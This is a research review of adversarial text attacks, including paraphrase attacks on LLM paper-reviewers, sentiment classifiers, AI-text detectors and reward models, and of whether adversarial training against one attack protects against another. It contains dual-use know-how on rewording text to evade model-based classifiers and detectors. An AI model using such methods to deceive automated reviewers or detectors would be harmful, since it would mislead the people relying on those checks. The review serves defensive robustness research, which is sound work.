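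The paraphraser of Roth and colleagues preserved sentiment much less often after it was trained to mislead a classifier. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports a better result for an attack on a language model that scores academic papers. Three annotators, all PhD students or researchers in the field, found that abstracts paraphrased to raise the score were about as natural and as close in meaning to the originals as ordinary paraphrases were. That attack may have needed less distortion, or abstracts may be easier than short reviews to paraphrase without changing their meaning.

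Other recent reader tests are also small, and the developers of the attacks ran them. For *TF-Attack* (2024), ten crowd workers judged 100 successful examples from two sets of film reviews. On IMDB, they labelled 93% of the originals and 87% of the altered texts correctly. But the researchers left out ratings that differed widely before averaging, which may hide disagreement about difficult texts. Four people rated the examples for *Q-FAKER* (2025), which uses a language model to write attacks without querying the classifier. They found that the texts preserved meaning well and read naturally.

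Researchers increasingly use language models as judges alongside human readers. *LBA* used GPT-4o to assess the meaning and fluency of altered texts. Using a model is much cheaper than hiring readers, but rewording can also mislead the model, as the attacks on GPT-4o as a classifier showed. If the model gives an altered text a new label, the meaning may have changed, or the model may have made the same mistake as the classifier.

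A judge can also be too lenient. *SPARTA* (2025) compared the verdicts of a judge based on the language model Qwen3 with those of the researchers on 310 pairs of original and altered prompts for an image-analysis system. Most of the judge's errors were among the pairs it gave the top score of 5, and the researchers did not accept many of these pairs as paraphrases. The judge gave a 5 even to some prompts more than twice as long as the originals.

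## Classifiers hardened against one kind of attack and tested on another

Training a classifier on synonym-swapped texts usually gives it some protection against other word swaps. In the clearest direct test, from 2020, this training gave almost no protection against texts rewritten by a program, and training on those rewrites gave no protection against word swaps. The test was small, and its rewrites changed the texts more than paraphrasing would. Most later experiments with other attacks found a similar pattern.

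### Stored examples and fresh attacks

Researchers test whether protection carries over from attack A to attack B by training a classifier on texts altered by A, then measuring its accuracy on new texts altered by each attack. They compare the results with those of a classifier that had no adversarial training. If accuracy rises on A but not on B, the protection has not carried over. If it rises on neither, the training has failed, and researchers learn nothing about transfer.

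In many experiments, researchers attack the original classifier once, keep the texts that fooled it, and test the hardened classifier on those same texts. In others, they attack the hardened classifier afresh, so that the search can find its remaining weaknesses. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, showed how much this choice matters. They attacked a BERT classifier with TextFooler, then trained two more undefended copies on the same data, changing only the random seed (which fixes the random choices made during training). The table gives percentage accuracy on the altered texts. SST-2 is a collection of short extracts from film reviews.

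| BERT classifier | SST-2, stored | SST-2, fresh | IMDB, stored | IMDB, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.7 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| First copy | 45.4 | 3.5 | 76.6 | 1.6 |
| Second copy | 45.8 | 3.0 | 76.2 | 2.5 |

Retraining the model with a new random seed raised accuracy on the stored IMDB reviews from 3.5% to more than 76%, but a fresh attack fooled the retrained copies as easily as the original. Many of TextFooler's examples evidently depend on chance details of one training run. A replay test therefore needs a copy retrained without the defence as its baseline. Otherwise, a gain that any retraining would bring is attributed to the defence. Some papers left out which kind of test was run, so Si and colleagues had to email their authors to find out.

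### Reviews moved to another product category

Wang and colleagues designed CAT-Gen to attack classifiers that sort product reviews by sentiment. It rewrites a review to be about a different kind of product, on the assumption that the kind of product doesn't affect whether the review is favourable. An encoder turns the review into a list of numbers, and a decoder writes a new review from those numbers and a requested product category. The researchers first trained the two networks to copy reviews. They then trained the decoder to write reviews that a separate classifier would assign to the requested category, with a penalty for straying from the original text.

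To attack a review, CAT-Gen tries every other category and chooses

a* = argmax over a′ ≠ a of −log p(y | s_a′)

where a is the review's own category, s_a′ is the version written for category a′, and p is the probability that the sentiment classifier gives to the correct label y. If the version about phones leaves this probability at 0.3 and the version about books leaves it at 0.8, the attack chooses phones.

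CAT-Gen's rewrites share much less wording with the originals than synonym-swapped texts do. Their BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap in runs of up to four words, was 38.8, compared with 68.9 for TextFooler and 64.3 for Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm.

Wang and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network trained on 160,000 Amazon reviews of at most 25 tokens from ten product categories. For each of the three attacks, they collected examples that had fooled the network and held out about 1,000 for testing. They then added some of the remaining examples from one attack to the training data and retrained the network. The table gives percentage accuracy.

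| Training data | Ordinary reviews | TextFooler examples | Genetic algorithm examples | CAT-Gen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 91.9 | 84.7 | 82.9 | 49.3 |
| With TextFooler examples | 92.7 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 52.7 |
| With genetic algorithm examples | 92.2 | 86.4 | 94.6 | 51.2 |
| With CAT-Gen examples | 92.4 | 84.4 | 83.4 | 92.5 |

Training on CAT-Gen's examples removed 85% of the errors on held-out CAT-Gen examples. Training on TextFooler's examples removed 7% of those errors, and training on the genetic algorithm's removed 4%. With about 1,000 test texts, gains this small could be due to chance. CAT-Gen training changed accuracy on the two synonym attacks by −0.3 and +0.5 percentage points. Protection carried over between the synonym attacks. Training on TextFooler's examples helped slightly more against the genetic algorithm's examples (5.7 points) than against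 TextFooler's own (4.8 points).

All these figures come from replayed examples. The baseline in the top row is a retrained copy, since the original network was wrong on every stored example by definition. Retraining alone was enough for the network to classify correctly about 85% of TextFooler's examples but only half of CAT-Gen's. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that CAT-Gen finds deeper weaknesses. *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* (2021) similarly reports that, on most datasets, its own attack stayed effective after retraining, while rival attacks largely failed.

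But Wang and colleagues assumed that CAT-Gen's rewriting left the label unchanged. If many of the examples had changed sentiment, they would also still count as successful attacks after retraining, because any good classifier would disagree with the stored label. In one example, a favourable review of an "amazing knife" became a review of an "amazing case" for an iPhone. The original reviewer had "only switched" after tiring of the same old knife, and the rewrite changed this phrase to "only problem". The classifier changed its answer to negative, which is not clearly wrong.

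The 92.5% could also come from a shortcut. Every stored example is a text that the original network got wrong, and there are only two labels, so a network that learned to recognise CAT-Gen's style could score well by reversing its usual answer. *Adapters Mixup* (2024) gives some reason to suspect such shortcuts. One of its classifiers, trained only on texts altered by BAE and a second word-level attack, was right on 45.8% of ordinary IMDB reviews, slightly worse than guessing, but on 80.3% of reviews altered by PWWS, an attack absent from its training. It was evidently relying on some feature of altered texts other than their sentiment. A fresh CAT-Gen attack on the retrained network would have been a better test.

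CAT-Gen is also an imperfect stand-in for sentence rewriting. Its texts are not paraphrases, because a review of a phone case does not mean the same as a review of a knife. A faithful paraphrase would keep more of the original content, so training on synonyms might protect better against it. The failure of that training to protect against CAT-Gen is therefore good evidence about one small network and one unusually free kind of rewrite, but weak evidence about paraphrases and modern classifiers.

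### From one set of synonyms to another

Training against an attack often gives only modest protection, even when the same attack is run again on the retrained classifier. Jin and colleagues collected TextFooler examples from two training sets, added them to the original data, trained BERT from scratch and attacked it again. On single-sentence film reviews, after-attack accuracy rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and the share of words the attack had to change rose from 16.7% to 21.0%. On SNLI, after-attack accuracy rose from 4.0% to 8.3%.

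Training classifiers against some word-level attacks and testing them on others gives mixed but mostly positive results. *Adapters Mixup* trained classifiers on ordinary texts together with examples from BAE and the second attack, which improved accuracy on altered texts from TextFooler and PWWS in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was on SST-2, where accuracy on PWWS's texts fell from 67.7% to 50.5%, although accuracy on TextFooler's texts rose from 42.4% to 52.3%. The training also lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by three to five percentage points on every dataset. The undefended classifiers' high scores suggest that the test replayed stored examples, so it probably overstates the protection against a fresh attack.

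Transfer also depends on which synonyms the defender expects. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested three defences that rely on a list of synonyms. SAFER averages a classifier's answers over many randomly swapped copies of a text. DNE and ASCC train the classifier on mixtures of each word's embedding with those of its synonyms. The researchers gave each defence first a different list from the attacker's, then the same list. The table gives percentage accuracy on AG News under a fresh TextFooler attack. An undefended BERT classifier scored 19.1% under this attack.

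| Defence | Different synonym list | Attacker's synonym list |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 46.6 |
| DNE | 28.7 | 44.9 |
| ASCC | 28.2 | 39.0 |

Each defence lost more than half of its gain when the attacker and defender used different synonym lists, even though the lists overlapped considerably. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also had entries in the attacker's list, which contained 73% of the defender's synonyms for those words. Protection that weakens this much between two synonym lists probably also weakens when an attack changes sentence structure.

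### Training against single-word changes

A restricted attack makes it possible to measure protection more completely. In their work on single-word changes, Xu and colleagues define κ(w), a word's flip capability, as the share of correctly classified sentences whose label the word can change by replacing one of their words. They define a classifier's robustness ρ as the share of all sentence–word pairs for which no such replacement changes the label. The two measures are related by

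ρ = 1 − (1/|V|) Σ κ(w)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary V. Suppose a vocabulary has three words with flip capabilities of 0.30, 0.06 and 0. Their average is 0.12, so ρ is 0.88. The equation holds because both measures count entries in the same table, with a row for each sentence, a column for each word, and a 1 wherever the word can flip the sentence. Each κ is the average of one column, and 1 − ρ is the average of the whole table.

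For a BERT classifier, ρ was 90.9% on news and 83.8% on film reviews. Computing ρ exactly took days, so the researchers developed a method to estimate it, which uses gradients to try the most promising replacements first. The method can miss successful replacements, so it gives an upper limit on ρ.

SP-Attack changes one word in a sentence. It tries the 50 words with the highest estimated flip capability at every position and, among the versions that fool the classifier, picks the one with the best combination of similarity and fluency. Estimating flip capability requires access to the classifier's gradients, which TextFooler does not need. Human raters gave the original label to 87% of SP-Attack's news items and 93% of its film reviews, compared with 80% and 69% for TextFooler, so most of SP-Attack's successes appear to be real errors by the classifier.

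The corresponding defence, SP-Defense, continues a classifier's training on altered sentences. Half of each training batch contains the word replacements that, judging by the gradient, will do the most harm. The other half mixes unaltered sentences with sentences whose replacement words are either random or much more common under other labels.

Almost any noise in the training data would have provided some of SP-Defense's protection. On news, SP-Defense cut SP-Attack's success rate against BERT from 82.7% to 33.7%, while extra training on randomly chosen replacements alone cut it to 66.2%. Chandler reported that the new system almost halved the 66% attack success rate left by a competing method, which was presumably this random training. Results also varied between classifiers and datasets. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the success rate on film reviews did not fall (73.2% before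 and 73.4% after).

The study also tests the opposite direction, training on an attack that may change several words and testing on SP-Attack, which changes one. The training attack, A2T, is a fast word-substitution attack designed for adversarial training. Training BERT on A2T's examples lowered SP-Attack's success rate on all four datasets, by 4.8 to 24.2 percentage points. Training on random replacements was less effective on every dataset, so some of the protection was specific to adversarial examples.

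SP-Defense is designed to defend against single-word changes. It also partially protects against TextFooler, BAE and CLARE, which may change several words, partly because these attacks sometimes change only one. Before any defence was applied, 49% of TextFooler's successful attacks on film reviews and 66% of CLARE's changed a single word. On news, the shares were 17% and 39%. Rewrites that move the subject of a sentence have no similar overlap with single-word changes.

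### R&R against a filter and SHIELD

*R&R* tests a more flexible attack against two defences that do not train on examples from any attack. One is the filter that removes hard-to-predict words. The other, SHIELD, replaces a classifier's last layer with several alternatives and combines them partly at random, which makes the confidence scores less useful to an attacker. The table gives percentage success rates against BERT, counting only altered texts with a similarity score above 0.95.

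| Attack | AG News, no defence | AG News, filter | AG News, SHIELD | Fake news, no defence | Fake news, filter | Fake news, SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 16.8 | 6.2 | 8.2 | 29.9 | 13.8 | 16.7 |
| CLARE | 28.8 | 5.6 | 18.2 | 48.9 | 19.0 | 51.1 |
| R&R | 54.1 | 22.3 | 30.6 | 57.0 | 23.1 | 59.4 |

R&R remained the strongest attack under both defences, but the filter removed 59% of its successes on each dataset. R&R's developers conclude that existing defences cannot effectively stop it, which is too pessimistic about the filter. On AG News, R&R led under both defences mainly because its success rate was much higher without them. The filter removed a similar share of TextFooler's successes (63%), and SHIELD removed a larger share of R&R's (43%) than of CLARE's (37%). On fake news, SHIELD gave no protection against R&R or CLARE, though it nearly halved TextFooler's success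 rate.

The researchers tested the filter on examples they had generated by attacking the undefended classifier, but ran new attacks on the SHIELD classifier. An attacker who knew about the filter could search for texts that would pass it, so these results may overstate how well the filter works.

### Cross-attack tests from 2025 and 2026

The most thorough recent test, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, covers models that score texts instead of assigning labels. These include rerankers, which order search results, and reward models, which score chatbot replies. One attack replaces words in a bad text with a masked language model's suggestions until the text outscores a good one. Another inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the score rises. The paper runs every attack anew on each hardened model.

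The word-swap attack almost always succeeded eventually, so the number of edits it needed is more informative than its success rate. The table gives that number (higher is better for the defender) and the success rate of sentence insertion in percent (lower is better). The training examples in the second row contain tokens swapped using gradients.

| Training | Reranker: edits needed | Reranker: insertion success | Reward model: edits needed | Reward model: insertion success |
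|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 21.1 | 48.6 | 2.33 |
| On token swaps | 111 | 21.8 | 76.2 | 2.04 |
| On inserted content | 82.5 | 0.20 | 73.5 | 0.03 |
| On several attacks combined | 116 | 0.32 | 83.1 | 0.03 |

The rerankers showed the same pattern as the CAT-Gen experiment. Training them on word swaps did not help against inserted content, or vice versa. With reward models, however, training on inserted content protected against word swaps almost as well as training on swaps did. Whether training against one attack protects against another can therefore depend on the model. Combined training protected both kinds of model against both attacks. The combination excluded paraphrases because training on them had given only weak and inconsistent gains.

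In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained spam filters for text messages on some attacks and tested them on others. Protection carried over almost completely between similar attacks, but the filters remained substantially weaker against homoglyphs, which are characters from other alphabets that look like ordinary letters. The altered messages used for training came from the test set, so the two sets may have overlapped, which would make the hardened filters look better than they are. Most of the attacks change characters, one replaces words, and none rewrites a sentence.

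Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, compared word swaps with whole-sentence rewrites on five Bangla sentiment classifiers. They trained each classifier on paraphrases, on back-translations (sentences translated into English and back), or on examples from all their attacks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded after training, averaged over the five classifiers and four datasets.

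| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Back-translation | 22.9 | 20.9 | 20.7 |
| TextFooler | 33.5 | 32.0 | 30.9 |
| BAE | 56.2 | 54.8 | 51.7 |

Ahmed and colleagues infer that training on one attack also protects against others. The table cannot establish this, because it has no undefended classifiers for comparison. The differences between the columns are small, and each result comes from a single random seed. Training on paraphrases did not give the best protection against paraphrases. Either these kinds of training protect about equally well against every attack, or none of them provides much protection.

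Detectors of AI-generated text can be attacked with either synonym swaps or paraphrases. *Kill two birds with one stone* (2025) describes a detector trained with random noise to resist attacks. On unfamiliar kinds of text, it was right 91.25% of the time after synonym replacement and 68.73% of the time after a language model had paraphrased the AI-generated texts. The swaps replaced only a fifth of the words, so the paraphrases may have been harder to classify simply because they changed more of the text.

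In a public contest, paraphrasing and synonym substitution were about equally hard for detectors to resist. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) reports that detectors had the most trouble with homoglyphs (a score of 49.2%), paraphrases (60.6%) and synonyms (61.3%), even though the entrants had access to the code that generated the attacks. Knowing the attack was enough to handle several simpler changes, such as added spaces or missing articles, but not these three.

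### Why protection stays near the training examples

Adversarial training on attack A tries to solve

minimise over f: average over (x, y) of [ max over u in Δ_A(x) of loss(f(u), y) ]

where f is the classifier, y is the correct label of text x, and Δ_A(x) is the set of altered versions that A may produce. A text outside that set has no direct effect on the result. If A is synonym substitution, a change from passive to active voice is outside the set, so a classifier could reach a perfect score on this objective and still fail on every such rewrite.

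A very simple classifier shows what one training step changes. Suppose it gives each word a weight towards World and adds up the weights to choose between World and Business. It sees the swapped headline "Turkey is put on course for EU affiliation", labelled World, and gives that label a probability of 0.4. A standard training step adds

step size × (1 − 0.4)

to the weight of each word in the headline. With a step size of 0.5, "course" and "affiliation" each gain 0.3. The weight of "full" does not change, because "full" is not in the headline. If "full" was what made the classifier mistake the active-voice rewrite for a business story, that error remains. "Turkey" and "EU" also gain 0.3 each, which helps the rewrite a little, since it contains both words.

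In BERT, words share most of the model's parameters, so training on one word can change how the model treats another. This probably explains why training on TextFooler's synonyms helps against other synonyms. But training covers only a tiny part of the substitutions it is meant to protect against.

The single-word study shows the resulting gap between training sentences and new ones. On film reviews, SP-Defense reduced the share of sentence–word pairs that could flip BERT's answer from 13.6% to 0.2% for training sentences, but only from 22.8% to 16.9% for new ones. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, an average of roughly 5,000 could still flip the answer for a new sentence, and an attacker needs only one that fits. This helps explain why SP-Attack still succeeded on most reviews.

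One way to cover more of the set is to train on points between the examples. Si and colleagues mix the internal representations of two training texts, xᵢ and xⱼ, and mix their labels in the same proportion:

x̂ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

With λ = 0.7, the mixture is 70% one text and 30% the other. On IMDB, an undefended RoBERTa classifier had 6.4% accuracy under a fresh TextFooler attack. Training on TextFooler's examples raised this to 12.5%, and adding mixtures raised it to 51.8%. BERT gained much less, rising from 1.6% to 17.4% with the better of two mixing methods.

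Li and colleagues trained BERT on harmful shifts of its word embeddings, without using examples from any attack. They varied how far the embeddings could move, and raising the limit from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy on AG News under TextFooler from 21.8% to 45.2%. Their best version reached 51.5% under TextFooler and 41.8% under BERT-Attack, up from 19.1% and 27.2% without a defence. The protection therefore carries over to attacks not used in training, at least among word-level attacks. They also found that accuracy eventually falls if the search for harmful shifts goes on too long, perhaps because the shifted texts no longer resemble real ones.

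Training against one attack is therefore most likely to protect against another when the two produce many of the same texts or exploit the same words. Training on synonym swaps should help more against a paraphrase that keeps most of the original's content words than against a CAT-Gen review about a new product. Researchers could test this by measuring a hardened classifier's accuracy separately on rewrites that keep many of the original words and on those that keep few.

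## Classifiers trained on rewritten sentences

Training a classifier on paraphrases usually makes it more reliable on other paraphrases from the same program, and sometimes on those from a different one. There is much less evidence that this training protects against other kinds of attack. Poor paraphrases can lower accuracy on ordinary text, so researchers usually filter them out before training.

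### The recipe and its weak points

The method has four steps:

1. Generate one or more paraphrases of each training text.
2. Discard the paraphrases that seem to change the meaning.
3. Give each remaining paraphrase the label of its original.
4. Train the classifier on the originals and the paraphrases together.

A large language model can now do the first step from a short instruction. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026), a comparison of ways to add training data, tells the model to keep the exact meaning and emotional tone. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) asks the model for three rewrites in each of seven styles, so one training example can yield 21 new ones.

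The third step is risky because nobody checks the copied label. If a paraphraser turns "not worth seeing" into "worth seeing", the classifier learns to treat praise as criticism. Filtering reduces such errors but also removes good paraphrases. Suppose 200 of 1,000 paraphrases no longer fit their label. A filter that removes 150 of these, along with 160 of the 800 good ones, leaves 690 paraphrases, of which 50 (7%) have the wrong label. A stricter filter would leave fewer errors but would also tend to remove the paraphrases that differ most from their originals, which are the most useful for training.

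*Filtering with Confidence* (2025) describes the same trade-off: stricter filters let in fewer paraphrases with wrong labels but leave less variety. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.85 for the detector of AI-generated text in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, because in early tests lower cut-offs had let in paraphrases with changed meanings and higher ones had removed useful variety. A similarity filter can still miss the most important errors, those that change the label, because similarity scores did not reliably predict whether human readers would keep the original label.

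Unnatural wording is another risk, because if the paraphrases mostly have the same label, a classifier can learn to rely on the paraphraser's style and ignore the text's meaning. Examples written by ChatGPT may also add noise and lower accuracy for labels that already have plenty of examples, according to the survey *Multimodal Large Language Models for Image, Text, and Speech Data Augmentation* (2025).

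The computation needed depends on how often the paraphraser has to run. The rewrites for the malicious-instruction detector were generated once and reused in every experiment. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) instead alternates between updating a detector and updating its attacker, which requires new rewrites throughout training.

### Paraphrasing to a chosen sentence structure

SCPN (syntactically controlled paraphrase network) paraphrases a sentence using a given grammatical structure. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained it on more than 50 million pairs of English sentences. A translation program had produced one sentence of each pair by translating a Czech version of the other into English. A program called a parser then worked out the grammatical structure of both sentences. SCPN learned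 to write the second sentence of each pair from the first sentence and the second one's structure.

Users can give SCPN a template, which specifies only the top two levels of a sentence's structure. For "She drove home", the template is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A second network fills in the rest of the structure, and SCPN then chooses the words. One template turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A classifier labelled the original correctly but got the new version wrong.

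Some templates do not suit some sentences, so Iyyer and colleagues discarded paraphrases that shared too few words with the original or had a low similarity score. They then had crowd workers rate 100 of the remaining pairs. In 18% of the ratings, the new sentence was not a paraphrase, and in another 19% it was a paraphrase but ungrammatical.

The attack used ten templates to paraphrase each test text. A text counted as broken if the classifier, a recurrent network, labelled the original correctly but at least one paraphrase wrongly. The researchers then used the same templates to paraphrase the training texts, added these paraphrases to the training data, and retrained the network. For comparison, they did the same with paraphrases made by translating texts into Czech and back, which gives no control over sentence structure. All figures are percentages.

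| Texts | Paraphrases | Broken before | Broken after | Ordinary accuracy before | Ordinary accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | SCPN | 41.8 | 31.4 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| Film reviews | Back-translation | 20.2 | 20.0 | 83.1 | 82.3 |
| Sentence pairs (entailment) | SCPN | 33.8 | 19.8 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| Sentence pairs (entailment) | Back-translation | 20.4 | 11.2 | 82.1 | 82.0 |

Training on SCPN's paraphrases prevented about a quarter of the breaks on film reviews and two-fifths on sentence pairs, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Training on back-translations helped with the short, simple sentence pairs but not with the reviews. Iyyer and colleagues attribute the failure on reviews to a lack of variety in the back-translations. In a separate test, 28.7% of back-translated sentences had the same template as their originals.

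This test avoids the problem with stored adversarial examples because SCPN generates paraphrases without using the classifier, so the retrained network was tested against the same attack as the original. However, the training and test paraphrases used the same templates, and the researchers caution that the result applies only to those templates.

Part of the improvement could also come from the retrained network learning to keep the original label even when it no longer fits the paraphrase. Crowd workers gave the original label to only 77.1% of the film-review paraphrases that had fooled the network. In many of the other cases, the network's changed answer may have been correct.

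Huang and Chang (2021), in *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, built a similar paraphraser, SynPG, that learns from ordinary sentences. SynPG separates a sentence into an unordered list of its words and a description of its structure, and learns to rebuild the sentence from the two. To paraphrase, it combines the same words with a different structure. During training, it drops each word from the list with a probability of 40%, so it learns to add words that aren't in the list. From "these children are gonna die if we don't act now", it produced "if we don't act now, these children will die".

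An unordered list of words, like a sum of word embeddings, does not record who did what to whom, so Huang and Chang rely on the network to infer a sensible order. Raters judged that 23.7% of SynPG's outputs were not paraphrases, compared with 14.0% for back-translation. But 28.9% of SynPG's outputs were grammatical paraphrases with the requested structure, compared with 11.0% for back-translation.

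Huang and Chang tested SynPG as a defence by adding four SynPG paraphrases of each training text to the training data. They then attacked the classifier with five SCPN paraphrases of each test text. The training and test paraphrases came from different programs, so this is a harder test than the one in the SCPN paper. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Predictions changed before | Predictions changed after | Ordinary accuracy before | Ordinary accuracy after |
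|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 46.7 | 39.6 | 91.9 | 88.9 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) | 52.8 | 35.5 | 84.1 | 80.1 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 58.3 | 33.9 | 63.2 | 60.7 |

The classifier became more stable on all three tasks, but its ordinary accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Stability improved most on RTE, but that result is the hardest to interpret because stable answers can still be wrong. RTE has two labels, so 60.7% accuracy is not far above guessing, and a classifier that gave every pair the same answer would never change its prediction.

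### Rewarding paraphrases that confuse the classifier

Kassem and Saad developed TPRL (targeted paraphrasing via reinforcement learning) to concentrate on sentences that are difficult for a classifier. SCPN and SynPG do not take this difficulty into account.

They first trained FLAN-T5, a language model from Google, to write varied paraphrases. From 560,550 sentence pairs, they removed those with too many words in common, too similar a word order or too little similarity in meaning. This left 96,073. They then trained the paraphraser further with the reward

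r = 0.5 · (1 − p) + 0.5 · MI

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label after reading the paraphrase, and MI is the mutual implication score. A separate penalty kept the model from drifting too far from the original paraphraser.

Because the reward is a sum, a high score on one part can make up for a low score on the other. A rewrite that reverses the meaning might have p = 0.02 and MI = 0.05, which earns 0.49 + 0.025 = 0.515. A faithful rewrite that the classifier still labels correctly, with p = 0.95 and MI = 0.98, also earns 0.515. Roth and colleagues' reward is zero for a paraphrase that fails a validity check. Kassem and Saad instead relied on their MI filter, which they applied only after training the paraphraser.

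On average, TPRL added only 359 rewrites to the 6,920 training texts in SST-2 and 3,825 to the 120,000 in AG News.

Kassem and Saad also used the paraphraser from before reinforcement learning to see whether targeting mattered. Its outputs failed the MI filter on three of the five datasets, including SST-2, so the clearest comparisons are on AG News and SST-5, which contains film reviews with five grades of sentiment. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary AG News items. DeBERTa is a more recent variant of BERT.

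| Classifier | No paraphrases | Untargeted | Targeted (TPRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 93.97 | 94.17 | 94.46 |
| BERT-large | 94.18 | 94.42 | 94.36 |
| RoBERTa-base | 93.78 | 93.78 | 93.93 |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.92 | 93.86 | 94.21 |
| DeBERTa-large | 93.92 | 93.85 | 94.22 |

Targeted paraphrases gave the higher accuracy for four of the five classifiers, by at most 0.37 percentage points. On SST-5, they gave the higher accuracy in three of four comparisons, by at most 0.68 points. The researchers used a single random seed, so differences this small could be due to chance.

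The difference was larger on adversarial texts. The next table gives percentage accuracy on each method's paraphrases, averaged over the five classifiers, before and after training on paraphrases from the same method. StyleAdv rewrites texts in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, poetry, song lyrics or tweets. The last column shows how often human readers still assigned the original sentiment to a small sample of adversarial examples from SST-2.

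| Paraphrases | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Original sentiment kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | 78.6 | 72.3 | 51.5 |
| StyleAdv | 30.9 | 52.2 | 32.2 |
| Untargeted | 70.0 | 70.6 | – |
| TPRL | 37.7 | 45.4 | 72 |

Training on untargeted paraphrases barely changed accuracy, while training on TPRL's paraphrases raised it by nearly eight points. The classifiers still misclassified more than half of TPRL's paraphrases, at least according to the labels copied from the original texts.

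StyleAdv brought by far the largest gain, but readers rejected the original label for about two-thirds of its samples. The classifiers had apparently learned to reproduce many wrong labels, and all five became less accurate on ordinary SST-2 reviews. Readers judged only 31 to 36 texts per method, but the gap between 72% and 32% is too wide to be only chance.

Readers gave SCPN's paraphrases the original text's label much less often here than in the original SCPN experiment (51.5% against 77.1%). For each text, Kassem and Saad had chosen the one of ten SCPN paraphrases with the highest scores for confusing the classifier and for MI. Selecting paraphrases that confuse the classifier favours those whose sentiment has really changed.

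Training on SCPN's output cut RoBERTa-large's accuracy on ordinary SST-2 reviews from 93.73% to 49.91%. This looks like a failed training run rather than a measure of the harm from bad paraphrases. SST-2 has two labels in roughly equal numbers, so a classifier that gave every review the same label would score about 50%. Training on StyleAdv's output also produced 49.91%. Several classifiers also share an accuracy of 72.09% on a dataset of offensive tweets, in one case after training on TPRL's own rewrites. The other four classifiers lost between 0.8 and 2.0 points on SST-2 after training on SCPN's paraphrases, which is probably closer to the usual loss.

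TPRL's benefit may come more from training on harder examples in general than from targeting one classifier's weak points. Kassem and Saad also trained classifiers on rewrites aimed at a different classifier, which improved ordinary accuracy on SST-2 in 14 of 17 cases. BERT-large reached 93.24% with rewrites aimed at DeBERTa, compared with 92.58% with rewrites aimed at itself.

### Weak results in models that score texts

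Paraphrase training did much worse in the February 2026 study *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. The study covers rerankers, reward models and retrievers, which find passages that match a search query.

These models differ from classifiers in a way that affects the recipe. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a paraphrase can shift its probabilities without changing its answer. A scoring model gives each text a number, and what counts is which text gets the higher one. When two texts have close scores, a small shift can reverse their order. There is also no label to copy from the original to the paraphrase. The researchers had Google's Gemma 3 model paraphrase each training text, and added a penalty in proportion to

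(score of original − score of paraphrase)²

The table compares this training with ordinary training and with a combined method. The first three columns of figures give the average number of crude edits, such as deleting a character or swapping two words, that an attack needed (higher is better for the defender). The last three give the percentage of attempts in which inserting an unrelated sentence raised a text's score (lower is better).

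| Model | Edits: ordinary | Edits: paraphrase | Edits: combined | Insertion: ordinary | Insertion: paraphrase | Insertion: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 62.7 | 62.0 | 163 | 31.2 | 29.6 | 10.4 |
| Reranker | 122 | 114 | 273 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 0.32 |
| Reward model | 97.9 | 128 | 276 | 2.33 | 2.23 | 0.03 |

Paraphrase training helped the reward model somewhat against edits and did almost nothing for the other two models. Stronger paraphrase training did not reliably help. The correlation between its strength and the number of edits an attack needed to succeed ranged from −0.24 to 0.20 across the three models and three kinds of editing attack. The correlation between the strength of training on crude edits and resistance to those edits was above 0.9 in all three models.

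The combined method trained classifiers on crude edits, token swaps chosen with gradients, shifted embeddings and inserted text, but not on paraphrases. It protected them best overall, though training on a single attack sometimes worked slightly better against that attack.

None of the attacks in the study was a paraphrase, so the results are little evidence of whether paraphrase training protects against paraphrases, and they do not contradict the SCPN and SynPG experiments. They are better evidence that paraphrase training fails to protect against other attacks, as in the CAT-Gen experiment, where training on rewrites barely changed accuracy on synonym swaps. The training paraphrases were also untargeted, the kind that had made little difference in Kassem and Saad's tests.

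### Detectors of machine-written text

A classifier that detects machine-written text usually labels each text "human" or "machine". Training it on rewritten sentences raises a special problem, because a human text paraphrased by a machine is partly machine-written. Whether the paraphrase should keep the label "human" depends on what the detector is for.

In the 2025 contest *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, nine teams could prepare their detectors for the attacks because they had the attack code and knew all the language models and subjects in advance. The score was the share of machine-written texts that a detector caught when its threshold wrongly flagged 5% of human texts. Paraphrases and synonym swaps were still among the hardest attacks, with average scores of about 61%. The organisers suggest that cleaning up a text can remove added spaces but cannot restore the original wording.

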